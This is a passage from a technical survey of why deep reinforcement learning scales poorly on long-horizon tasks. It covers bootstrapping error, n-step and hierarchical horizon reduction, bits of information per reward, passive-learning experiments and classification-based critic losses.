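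For the 37th choice, A always leads to success and B to failure, so the product is $+\tfrac14$ in every episode. For each of the other 99 choices, the product is $+\tfrac14$ or $-\tfrac14$ at random. After one episode, all 100 parameters have moved the same distance, so the updates don't show which choice affected the outcome.

Averaging over $M$ episodes leaves the useful part at $\tfrac14$, while the random parts shrink:

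$$\text{squared signal} = \frac{1}{16}, \qquad \text{squared noise} = \frac{99}{16M}$$

The two are equal when $M$ is 99 episodes, or 199 without the baseline. With the baseline, a task with $T$ choices takes $T-1$ episodes, so a task ten times as long takes about ten times as many. Each episode is also ten times as long, so the agent needs about a hundred times as many steps.

This case is easy because half of all episodes succeed. If the reward required ten particular choices to be right, only one episode in 1,024 would succeed, and rewards would be sparse as well as delayed.

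### Errors that build up through bootstrapping

Bootstrapping avoids much of this noise, but each estimate then inherits the error in the next one. Suppose every update leaves an estimate too high by a constant $e$, on top of whatever error the target already contains. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the total error $k$ steps before the end, where the true outcome is known, so $\epsilon_0 = 0$. Then

$$\epsilon_k = e + \gamma\,\epsilon_{k-1}$$

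Applying this $T$ times gives

$$\epsilon_T = e\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}) = e\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

With $e = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $T = 100$, the error at the start is 0.63. If the only reward is a 1 at the end, the true value at the start is about 0.37, so the error is larger than the value.

Errors in the agent's value estimates do harm only when they differ between actions, because only then can they change how the agent ranks the actions. Real errors do differ, and in a long task even small differences can change the ranking. A hundred steps from the goal, wasting one step lowers the true value by only about 0.004.

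Discounting limits the total error to $e/(1-\gamma)$, which is 1 in this example. But with a $\gamma$ of 0.99, a reward 4,000 steps away has almost no effect on what the agent learns. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lets the reward affect learning, but also raises the limit on the error to 10.

Errors also accumulate when they are random. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, the value error at any step of a fixed path equals the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. If those errors are random and nearly independent, many cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of steps. With an average squared TD error of 0.01, each step is off by about 0.1, but the typical error at the start of a 1,000-step path is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.01}$, or about 3.2. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee accurate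 values in a long task.

More episodes average out the noise in observed returns, but if the agent's updates are biased, its estimates will still be biased.

### The compromise of n-step returns

The compromise from the five-state chain, adding up several real rewards before bootstrapping, has this general form for $n$ rewards:

$$y = \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) + \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i\, r_{t+i}$$

The sum covers the real rewards, and the first term is the network's estimate of everything after them. Setting $n$ to 1 gives ordinary TD learning, and setting it to the length of the episode gives the full observed return. With 10-step returns, the chain of 100 steps takes ten updates instead of 100. If each update still adds an error of 0.01, the total is

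$$0.01 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{100}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 0.07$$

That is about a tenth of the one-step error. But longer returns bring back some noise, and in off-policy learning they also add a bias of their own, because the rewards depend on actions that the current policy might not choose. Suppose a robot makes a good turn, and the stored data show it falling over two steps later. A one-step target values the turn by what the current policy would do next, while a five-step target includes the fall, which lowers the turn's estimated value even if the current policy would have avoided it.

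Xu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one approximate formula. Let $T$ be the number of steps, $L$ the average squared TD error, and $A$ the average amount by which a stored action is worse than the current policy's own choice:

$$\text{squared error at the start} \approx \frac{T}{n}L + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^2 T^2A^2$$

Longer returns shrink the first term and enlarge the second. Over 1,000 steps with an $L$ of 0.01 throughout, the typical error falls from 3.2 with one-step targets to 1.0 with ten-step targets if the stored actions are as good as the policy's. If each stored action is instead worse than the policy's by 0.003 on average, the error falls only to 2.7 with two-step targets, then rises to 2.9 with ten-step targets. The best $n$ therefore depends on how good the data are and can differ between parts of an episode.

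### A billion transitions

Poor scaling on a long task could also come from too little data or poor exploration. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to rule out both. They used offline RL, in which the agent learns from a fixed dataset and never explores, and generated up to a billion transitions per task, about a thousand times the usual amount.

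The agent had to reach a given goal in as few steps as possible. In one task, a robot arm rearranged eight cubes. In two others, it pressed buttons to solve "Lights Out" puzzles, one with 20 buttons and one with 24. In the fourth, a simulated humanoid walked through a giant maze. Scripts collected the data by moving random cubes, pressing random buttons or walking to random places.

Park and colleagues also removed other difficulties. They gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and dropped goals that might require generalising beyond the data. They also ran the standard methods on versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, using data from the same scripts. The methods generally scaled well on these versions, which suggests that the scripts produced suitable data.

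The tests covered four standard methods. Flow behavioural cloning only imitates the actions in the data. IQL (implicit Q-learning) and SAC+BC, a version of SAC that stays close to the data, both learn values by one-step TD. CRL (contrastive RL) learns which states tend to follow an action and doesn't use TD.

None of the four methods solved all the tasks, and more data often made no difference. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC succeeded 17% of the time with a million transitions, 19% with 10 million or 100 million, and 16% with a billion. Almost all the successes came from one of the five test goals. With a billion transitions, it reached that goal 79% of the time and never reached the other four.

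The team then tried nine changes to SAC+BC without shortening the horizon. They enlarged the networks to as many as 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. They also tried Transformers, a more flexible policy, ten Q-networks instead of two, weight decay, other learning rates, other target-network update rates, larger batches and five times as much training. Some changes helped in the maze, but none worked on all four tasks. The networks already had layer normalisation, and some of the larger ones had residual connections, so the architectural changes that made large critics work elsewhere were not enough here.

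### What happened when they shortened the horizon

Replacing one-step targets with 25-step targets in the puzzles, and 50-step targets elsewhere, changed the results substantially. On the 20-button puzzle, the success rate of SAC+BC with $n$-step returns rose from 0% with a million transitions to 40% with 10 million and 71% with 100 million, then stayed at 71% with a billion. This is the clearest comparison in the study because the network size and type of loss were unchanged.

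Long tasks can be hard for the policy as well as the critic. Even with perfect value estimates, a single policy network has to learn the right action for every combination of state and distant goal. A hierarchy splits this work between a network that picks a nearby subgoal and another that picks actions to reach it.

Park and colleagues' own method, SHARSA, shortens the horizon for both. At each step, the agent does the following:

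1. A high-level network, trained to imitate the data, proposes 32 possible subgoals, which are states about 25 or 50 steps ahead.
2. A value function trained on $n$-step returns rates the proposals, and the agent takes the highest-rated one.
3. A low-level network, also trained by imitation, picks an action that leads towards the subgoal.

A variant, double SHARSA, also uses a value function to choose among low-level actions. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five goals. The cube and puzzle results are for a billion transitions, and the maze results are for 100 million.

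| Method | Shortened horizon | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| IQL | none | 0 | 19 | 12 | 17 |
| CRL | none | 0 | 19 | 12 | 76 |
| SAC+BC | none | 0 | 16 | 16 | 36 |
| SAC+BC with $n$-step returns | values | 0 | 71 | 36 | 91 |
| Hierarchical imitation | policy | 27 | 5 | 4 | 27 |
| HIQL (hierarchical IQL) | policy | 22 | 10 | 10 | 76 |
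| SHARSA | both | 21 | 96 | 71 | 53 |
| Double SHARSA | both | 16 | 98 | 72 | 68 |

The best remedy depended on the task. In the maze, $n$-step returns alone worked best. With the cubes, only the hierarchical methods succeeded at all, and plain hierarchical imitation, which uses no rewards, did slightly better than SHARSA. The two versions of SHARSA were the only methods that made real progress on all four tasks, but more data didn't always help them either. With the cubes, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% with 100 million transitions to 21% with a billion.

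The cube and puzzle tasks are both longer and more complicated than their small versions, so comparing the two can't show that length alone defeats the standard methods. Park and colleagues therefore also ran a simpler test, a *combination lock*. The lock has a row of up to 4,096 states, each with one right action and one wrong one. The right action moves the agent forward, the wrong one sends it back to the start, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end.

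They trained DQN on this task with one-step and 64-step targets, using data that covered every state and action. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the truth, and its success rate fell sooner as the lock got longer. Its value errors grew with distance from the end, as the formula for accumulated bias predicts. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

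### Is Q-learning scalable?

In the essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Park argues more broadly that current Q-learning methods don't scale to problems that need more than roughly 100 meaningful decisions. Park uses "scale" to mean solving longer and harder problems with more data and computation, rather than learning a larger number of equally hard ones.

The essay's main explanation is that bootstrapped targets, unlike the targets for next-word prediction, are biased, and these biases accumulate. Policy-gradient methods are less affected because they can average over returns of many lengths without relying on a strict chain of one-step updates, though this adds noise.

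The essay also points out that the best-known successes of RL, such as AlphaZero, OpenAI's Dota 2 agent and language models trained to reason, don't rely on one-step TD learning. This is weaker evidence because developers can easily generate new games and text, so they had little need for off-policy methods in those areas. The controlled experiments are better evidence, though they cover only agents that can't collect new data to correct their mistakes.

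Park doesn't claim that shortening the horizon solves the problem. With 50-step returns, a 4,000-step episode still needs a chain of 80 updates, and one ten times as long needs 800. SHARSA and $n$-step returns also assume that short stretches of the data are close to optimal.

### What a shorter horizon can hide

Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replied that shortening the horizon can discard information the agent needs to find the best policy, and that no amount of data or network capacity can then make up for the loss. They proved this with three small examples.

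In one example, the first action decides whether the agent earns a reward at the end, and everything in between looks the same either way. If training uses only short windows that begin after the first action and stop before the end, the data is the same whichever first action the agent took. In another example, two branches differ, but the network represents their states identically until after the window ends.

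Their remaining example shows how the objective can favor the wrong policy. At each of 11 steps, a greedy action earns 1 and a patient action earns 0, but even one greedy action brings a penalty of 100 at the end. An agent that counts only the first 11 rewards misses the penalty, so the greedy policy looks best to it. That policy's true return is −89, while the patient policy earns 0.

These proofs apply to methods that crop the data or cut off the return. An $n$-step return and the value function in SHARSA both add an estimate of the rewards that come after the last one counted. That estimate can include the penalty if the state records whether the agent has been greedy. The examples therefore don't directly undermine Park and colleagues' results, but they support Nidadala and Guthi's more general warning that success on a benchmark may depend on the structure of its tasks, and that short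 segments won't always contain what matters.

### Deciding when to trust the data

Long returns can also fail in practice when the stored actions are poor. In *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026) tested different values of $n$ in the giant humanoid maze, with agents that trained on stored data and then continued training in the maze. One-step TD never succeeded, four-step returns succeeded 38.4% of the time, and 64-step returns succeeded 6.1% of the time. Park and colleagues had reached 91% in a similar maze with 50-step returns. The two studies used different data and methods for choosing actions, so a value of $n$ that works well in one setting can work poorly in another.

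Abraham and colleagues' alternative, LQL, keeps one-step targets but adds a check based on longer sequences. Acting optimally from now on can't be worse, on average, than following the stored actions for a while and acting optimally afterwards. LQL penalises the critic's estimates if they violate this rule. The rule still holds when the stored actions are bad, but it constrains the estimates less. With sequences of 64 steps, LQL succeeded 75.7% of the time.

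The check also kept the values from diverging. Every reward in this maze is −1 or 0, so no true value can be positive. In 14 of 15 runs with one-step TD, the average estimate rose above zero, and the estimates grew to more than 900 in magnitude. With LQL they stayed in the possible range. Long horizons are therefore hard partly because of the same runaway growth that high replay ratios and oversized critics can cause. LQL's rule holds only on average, so applying it to single sequences introduces some bias when the environment is random. Even so, LQL did at least as well as one-step TD at every noise level in the tests.

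Xu and colleagues' method, HQL, extends the target past each stored action only if the critic rates that action at least as highly as the best of several alternatives. On a combination lock, one-step TD's error grew about a thousandfold as the lock went from 512 to 4,096 states, while 64-step TD failed as soon as the data contained any wrong actions. HQL avoided both problems. Across six groups of robot tasks, it succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 49% for eight steps, the best fixed number tested.

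About 77% of HQL's targets covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. On average, that shortens the chain of updates by only about a quarter, so the shorter chain alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain. Xu and colleagues think the gain comes from choosing which targets to extend. HQL still succeeded only 28% of the time in the giant humanoid maze, and it depends on the critic to rank actions correctly.

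Another way to avoid poor stored actions is to learn a model of the environment and let the current policy act inside it, but the model's errors also compound. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) notes that this compounding is worse with a fixed dataset, because the model isn't accurate everywhere.

### Joining short paths into long ones

Goal-reaching tasks allow a bigger shortcut, which is to build the value of a long route from the values of shorter ones. If an agent earns a reward of 1 on arrival and the shortest route takes $d$ steps, the value of the starting state is $\gamma^d$. The value of a route through a halfway point is then the product of the values of its two halves. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) trains a value function on such products. In the ideal case, the number of successive updates grows with the logarithm of the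 distance, so 12 rounds of joining segments can cover 4,096 steps. Systematic errors in the estimates for short segments would still add up, because the estimate for a long route combines all of them.

In tests on three of the earlier tasks with a billion transitions, Transitive RL succeeded 79% of the time in the maze, 97% on the 20-button puzzle and 51% on the 24-button puzzle. One-step TD succeeded 3%, 19% and 13% of the time. A method that learned the observed distances between states, without bootstrapping, succeeded 79%, 47% and 37% of the time. In these deterministic tasks with plentiful data, noise in the observed outcomes did much less harm than bias in the one-step targets.

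Transitive RL works only for reaching goals, and it assumes that actions have predictable results. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *GTRL* that when results are partly random, the method values a route by its luckiest examples in the data. Transitive RL also never compares a state and a goal unless both appear in the same recorded path. They fix both problems by adding a one-step TD target. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) builds estimates of long distances strictly from estimates of shorter ones, and its distances are more accurate than Transitive RL's. But this step recovers only the values of the behaviour in the data, so the method needs a separate multi-step procedure to find better routes.

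### Moving the reward closer to its cause

Some methods move the reward to earlier steps instead of improving how value estimates pass back through time. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) trains a network to predict an episode's final return from the steps so far. When an action changes that prediction, the agent receives the change as an immediate reward.

In the example with 100 choices, a perfect predictor would predict a reward of 0.5 until the 37th choice, then 1 or 0. The 37th choice would therefore receive +0.5 or −0.5, and each later choice would receive zero. The new rewards add up to the original return, apart from a constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

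The predictor is hard to train because it has to learn from the same delayed returns that the 37th choice matters. RUDDER therefore still has to solve credit assignment, now as a supervised learning problem. This can be worthwhile because the label for a finished episode never changes, so the network can train on it many times. But the predictor needs examples of both success and failure, and its mistakes give the agent misleading rewards.

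Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, estimates how likely each earlier action was, given the outcome. In the 100-choice example, a success raises the probability that the agent picked A at the 37th choice from one half to one. For every other choice, the probability stays at one half, so the action gets no credit. The agent also has to learn these probabilities from experience, which is hard when the outcome is rare.

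Hindsight experience replay, a 2017 method from Andrychowicz and colleagues, mainly addresses sparse rewards. If a robot tries to push a block to one place and the block ends up in another, the method stores the episode again as a successful attempt to reach the second place. Every episode then contains a success, but the method works only when the task can be described as reaching a goal. Relabelling also introduces a bias when results depend partly on chance. Chowdhury and colleagues correct this bias by accounting for how easily the agent could have reached the goal from other outcomes. Delay remains a problem even with relabelling, since the agents in Park and colleagues' experiments trained on relabelled goals and one-step TD learning still failed on most of the long tasks.

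## How much does a reward teach compared with a label?

An agent that guesses the code to a lock learns slowly, even though its reward is immediate, because each wrong guess rules out only one code. An agent given the right code as a label would learn it at once. We can measure this difference with information theory.

The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Surprising events carry more bits. Suppose an agent gives the right answer to a question a probability of $p$. If a label then reveals that answer, the agent gains

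$$-\log_2 p$$

bits, or one bit for every halving of the probability. At a probability of 1 in 8, that is 3 bits.

If the agent tries an answer and receives only a pass-or-fail reward, with success rate $p$, its average gain is at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average information per attempt is the information in a success times the probability of success, plus the information in a failure times the probability of failure. When the probability of success is $p = 0.01$, a success provides 6.6 bits but happens on average once in a hundred attempts, and each failure provides only about 0.014 bits.

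| Success rate $p$ | Bits per reward, on average | Bits from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 10 |

At a success rate of 0.01, the agent therefore needs about 82 attempts to gain as many bits as one label provides.

On average, a label never carries less information than a reward, because anyone who has the right answer can work out whether the agent's attempt was correct. The formulas give the reward a higher figure above a success rate of 0.5 because they compare an average with a single case. At $p = 0.9$, the reward's 0.47 bits is an average over successes and failures, while the label's 0.15 bits is what it carries when the expected answer turns out to be right. For three possible answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a label carries 1.49 bits on average, while an agent that picks its answers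 with those same probabilities gets 0.91 bits from a reward. The two signals are equal only when there are two possible answers, since a failure then identifies the right one.

### From LeCun's cake to bits per unit of compute

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made the comparison famous in the 2016 keynote *Predictive Learning* by likening machine learning to a cake. Synced (2019) reports that LeCun later updated the slide. In the version LeCun (2017) presented soon after the keynote, RL is the cherry, with "a few bits for some samples", and supervised learning is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. The cake itself is predicting missing parts of the input, such as the next frames of a video, with millions of bits per sample. By 2019, LeCun (2019) was calling this self-supervised learning.

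LeCun's numbers measure how much the machine has to predict rather than how much it learns. Much of a video frame can be predicted from the previous one, and much of the rest is irrelevant to any task. Even the 2017 slides describe the millions of bits as unreliable.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates how much information a language model can learn from each token. Early in pretraining, when the model is learning to predict text, the maximum is roughly 16 bits, enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Once the model predicts text well, this falls to around 3 bits. In RL, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most one bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. If the task takes a million tokens, the maximum is a millionth of a bit per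 token. Since reading and writing a token take roughly the same computation, Ord treats these figures as information per unit of compute.

Ord's count assumes the best case, a success rate of one half. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, pointed out that the success rate matters too, and split the calculation into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

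RL provides less information per token when episodes are long or the success rate is far from one half. With episodes of 10,000 tokens and a success rate of 0.01, it provides about 0.000008 bits per token, roughly 370,000 times less than late pretraining.

Patel also argued that RL is informative only late in training. The argument assumes that every tenfold rise in the success rate takes the same amount of compute, which would mean a model spends most of its training at success rates where rewards carry almost no information. That assumption is doubtful, because scaling laws describe a model's loss, not its success rate. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested the timing in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* by applying RL to a language model at many points during pretraining. RL worked very early, and on harder problems the choice of pretraining data mattered more than model size. So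 RL can become useful much sooner than Patel's argument suggests, although even these early models had already learned from text.

### Bits of unequal value

Ord acknowledges that the counts are only upper limits and that bits differ in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty forum comment is worth little. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and Patel, uses this difference to explain why RL can greatly improve a language model in a few hundred updates. It also points out that training a model word by word on its own successful answers works less well than RL, even though this training supplies far more bits.

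Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a language model with 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 new ones, which take up 208 bits. On school maths problems, RL raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it to 83%. With 120 new parameters, RL reached 95% and supervised training 84%. The researchers suggest that supervised training has to store irrelevant details of each solution because nothing marks which parts matter, whereas in RL, whatever affects success recurs across many attempts and the rest averages out. However, the worked solutions did not come from the model, which may also have put supervised training at a disadvantage.

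Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* used the bit count to predict that a small correction to a model's weights should have room for everything RL can teach. Training on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, one per attempt. A correction of the form $BA$, like the one Zhuang and colleagues used for critics, has about 3 million parameters at its smallest size in the model Thinking Machines trained. It matched the results of training all the weights. In supervised training on large datasets, small corrections ran out of capacity and fell behind.

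Both results support the view that RL supplies few bits, but they also show that few bits can be enough when a pretrained model already has most of the skill. An agent that starts from random parameters has to learn everything from its own experience, including how to interpret what it sees.

### Richer feedback and shared updates

A score for partial success can carry more information than a pass-or-fail reward, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is using one number per attempt, not RL itself.

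Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* tested how much denser feedback helps. The team first trained a language model on maths with RL. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on its own answers, using the RL-trained model as a teacher that graded every token. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, compared with 70 for RL, and used 50 to 100 times less compute. Some of that saving came from shorter answers and smaller batches. RL also had to search for a good strategy that the teacher already had, so the comparison overstates what denser feedback alone could do for an agent without a teacher.

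A learned critic also provides feedback at every step, in the form of the TD error. It learns from the same rewards and transitions, so it adds no outside information, but it can apply what it learned in one episode to later episodes that pass through similar states.

Pooling many attempts into one update raises the information per update, but not per attempt or per unit of compute. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with 512 attempts per update, so ten updates could draw on up to 5,120 bits, one per attempt. This helps explain rapid progress in a handful of updates, though every attempt still takes compute.

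Pooling can also discard information. Many language-model methods compare each attempt with the average of its group, so a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, all 32 attempts in a group fail about 72% of the time.

Perhaps the most important objection is that a reward depends on the agent's own actions. Thinking Machines compare learning from demonstrations to watching a chess grandmaster, who plays excellent moves from positions that a novice will rarely reach. A win or loss provides far less information, but it depends on the mistakes the novice actually makes.

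### When the agent gathers its own data

An agent that learns from its own behaviour also has to generate its own data, and when rewards are sparse it may never find a success to reinforce. If a reward depends on getting 20 two-way choices right, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. After 100,000 episodes, there is still a 91% chance that it has never received a reward. A larger network doesn't improve those odds unless it also changes how the agent explores.

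Even an agent that finds rewards can get stuck, because a weak policy gathers data it can learn little from, as in Schaul and colleagues' example with two situations. Adjusting the difficulty helps, as self-play does by giving the agent an opponent about as strong as itself. The chance of winning then stays near one half, so each result carries close to one bit of information. AlphaZero gets much more than that from each game, because its search also supplies a preferred move for every position.

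### The tandem experiments

Poor data is only part of the problem, because one agent can learn badly from the same data that another learns well from. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney tested this on 57 Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using pairs of DQN-type agents. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent started from different random parameters and trained on the same batches in the same order, but never chose an action during training. It generally did much worse than its partner. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

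The likely reason is that the data include few examples of the actions the active agent avoids. Suppose the active agent has learned that moving left is worth 10 and moving right is worth 5, so it nearly always moves left. The batches then rarely show a move to the right, and the passive agent's estimate for that move depends on how its network generalises. If the estimate is 12, the passive agent moves right whenever it plays. Because it learns only from the active agent's moves, it never corrects the mistake.

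Ostrovski and colleagues tested whether bootstrapping caused the passive agent's failure by giving it its partner's training targets, so that both networks had the same inputs and labels. The passive agent no longer overestimated values compared with its partner, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. In the related experiment with a copy of a well-trained agent, the copy's performance collapsed even when it learned from observed returns. Its predictions became accurate for the actions in the data, but not for rare ones.

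They also varied the data and the training:

| Change | Effect on the gap between the agents |
|---|---|
| Active agent takes more random actions | clearly smaller |
| Game sometimes repeats the previous action | little change |
| Passive agent samples from a larger replay buffer | appears later, but remains |
| Passive agent makes more updates on the same data | larger |
| 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data is its own | much smaller |
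| Half of the passive agent's data is its own | none |

The data therefore has to cover actions as well as states, especially the actions the learner would choose. Random actions by the active agent provide some of this coverage, but randomness in the game doesn't. More experience from the same policy may add very little. The passive agent also did much better when it learned to copy all of the active agent's value estimates, including those for actions the active agent had not taken.

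These results show a limit of counting bits, since the count doesn't measure whether the information is about the decisions the learner will make. With shared targets, both agents received exactly the same information, but only one learned to play.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture from their results that, without strong constraints, deep RL is unstable on almost any fixed data. But Agarwal and colleagues had obtained strong results from stored Atari data in 2020. Their datasets kept all 200 million transitions of a training run, while the standard buffer in the tandem experiments held only the latest million. Broad enough data can evidently replace some of the interaction.

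### Higher costs or worse scaling?

The information argument is strongest as an explanation of why RL needs so much experience. It is less clear whether it also explains why RL gains less from each increase in compute. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Ord estimated from OpenAI's results that RL training compute had to grow 10,000-fold to match the benefit of giving a model 100 times as much compute to answer with. In the web version, *How Well Does RL Scale*, he connected this to how little information rewards provide.

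A reader replied that a constant handicap can't reduce the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute. If each bit takes 10,000 times as much compute to learn, the curve shifts right by four factors of ten, but its slope stays the same. Ord agreed. The slope falls only if the compute needed per bit grows as training continues, which happens when episodes get longer.

As DeepSeek-R1 trained, the length of its answers grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps $n$. Total compute then grows as $n^2$, so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If performance rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be if answers stayed the same length. Ord roughly estimates that the slope for RL is about a third of that for pretraining, so longer episodes could explain much of the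 difference but not all of it.

By the same argument, larger networks might not help. *How Can LLM RL Work* compares giving more parameters to an agent that receives little information with enlarging a cave that only a trickle of water is filling. This fits Hilton and colleagues' finding that, for a given amount of compute, the best RL networks were smaller than the best generative models and trained on more experience.

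But a shortage of information would explain only why larger networks stop improving, not why they get worse, because a larger network trained on the same data receives as many bits as a smaller one. When a network gathers its own data, learning badly also leads it to collect worse experience, which can widen a gap that has another cause. Depth may also make incomplete coverage more harmful. On simple control tasks, Ostrovski and colleagues found that the passive agent fell further behind with deeper networks and less far behind with wider ones. That difference is in how networks generalise, not in how much information they receive. Creus Castanyer and colleagues shuffled the labels of an image dataset during training, and the deeper networks collapsed even though every image still came with a label worth up to 3.3 bits.

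## Does a different training objective restore scaling?

Researchers can train a network to predict different things from the same rewards and transitions. If larger networks start to help when only this training objective changes, the old objective was part of the reason for poor scaling. The two main changes researchers have tried are training the critic as a classifier and removing the bootstrapped target.

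### Turning values into categories

Most critics learn by regression, which minimises the squared difference between the predicted value and the TD target. Most large supervised networks learn by classification, with a cross-entropy loss that penalises them for giving the right category a low probability. SimbaV2's critic also learns this way. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference explains part of the gap in scaling.

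Their method divides the range of possible returns into bins. The critic outputs a probability $p_i$ for each bin, and its value estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. The TD target $y$ is the same bootstrapped number as before, but the program converts it into a probability for each bin. In the version that worked best, HL-Gauss, a bell curve centred on the target sets these probabilities:

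$$q_i = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_i - y}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{l_i - y}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the lower and upper edges of bin $i$, $\sigma$ is the width of the curve, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The program rescales the $q_i$ to add up to 1, and the loss is $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. Imani and White proposed HL-Gauss in 2018 for supervised regression.

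Suppose returns lie between 0 and 5, each bin has a width of 1, $\sigma$ is 0.75, and the target is 2.7. The table compares HL-Gauss with two simpler ways of making the label:

| Label | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL-Gauss | 0.012 | 0.164 | 0.481 | 0.303 | 0.040 |
| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One-hot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the bin centres, weighted by the HL-Gauss probabilities, recovers 2.70. The two-hot label also gives 2.7, because it divides the probability between the two nearest centres, 2.5 and 3.5. The one-hot label gives 2.5, and bootstrapping would pass this error on to earlier states. HL-Gauss also gives similar labels to similar values. If the target rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the one-hot label moves all its probability to the next bin, while the HL-Gauss label changes only a little.

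### Results with larger networks

The best evidence on scaling comes from agents that learn many games at once. Farebrother and colleagues trained a single actor-critic agent on 63 variants of the Atari game *Asteroids*, enlarging its network from at most 2 million parameters to 44 million. They trained each version five times, for 15 billion frames. With squared error, performance fell substantially once the network grew beyond an 18-layer residual design, but with HL-Gauss it kept rising slightly.

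In another test, one network learned 40 Atari games from stored data. With squared error, scores stopped improving beyond 34 layers, while with HL-Gauss they kept improving up to the largest network, which had 101 layers and 80 million parameters. That network scored about 45% higher than the best earlier result. Each configuration was run only once because the runs took so much compute, so small differences mean little.

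Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues had already obtained gains from larger models when they introduced this offline recipe in 2023. They used C51, an older algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of possible returns and trains with cross-entropy. Springenberg and colleagues reported in 2024 that offline actor-critic learning also scales to large models, again with a categorical loss. Farebrother and colleagues point out that neither study isolated which part of its recipe mattered for scaling.

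Cross-entropy doesn't always change how much an agent gains from a larger network. On 20 Atari games learned one at a time, Farebrother and colleagues varied the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts network from one to eight. HL-Gauss scored about 30% higher than squared error at every size, so extra parameters helped no more than they did with squared error. They also reported large gains with transformers (the networks behind language models) on the word game Wordle and on a simulated robot arm, but each of those comparisons used a single network size, so they provide little evidence about scaling.

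### Why classification helps

Switching to HL-Gauss changes both the form of the network's output and the loss. To separate the two effects, Farebrother and colleagues trained critics that output probabilities for bins, but kept squared error on the resulting average as the loss. These critics did no better than ordinary ones, so the loss matters more than the form of the output.

The method of making the labels also matters. When DQN agents learned single Atari games, two-hot labels did worse than squared error, although both recover the target exactly. HL-Gauss also beat C51, so predicting the distribution of returns isn't necessary. Farebrother and colleagues varied the number of bins and the width of the bell curve on 13 games. The best width, in units of return, was about the same regardless of the number of bins. This suggests that treating nearby returns as similar helps the critic,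 beyond the protection against overfitting that softer labels give.

Noise in the targets explains part of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error. Adding random noise to the rewards in stored Atari data hurt HL-Gauss less than squared error. In the paper's standard Atari setup, the game ignores the agent's choice 25% of the time and repeats the previous action. Without this randomness, the two methods performed about equally well. One caption states the opposite, but the main results support the text, since HL-Gauss clearly outperformed squared error in games with repeated actions.

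Changing targets explain another part of the advantage of classification losses. Lyle and colleagues had found that adding a large constant to the targets damages plasticity, a network's ability to fit new targets. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks to predict random numbers from CIFAR-10 images, with a constant added to every target that rose from 0 to 32 in four steps. Networks trained with squared error fitted each new set of targets more slowly, while those trained with classification losses reached about the same error each time.

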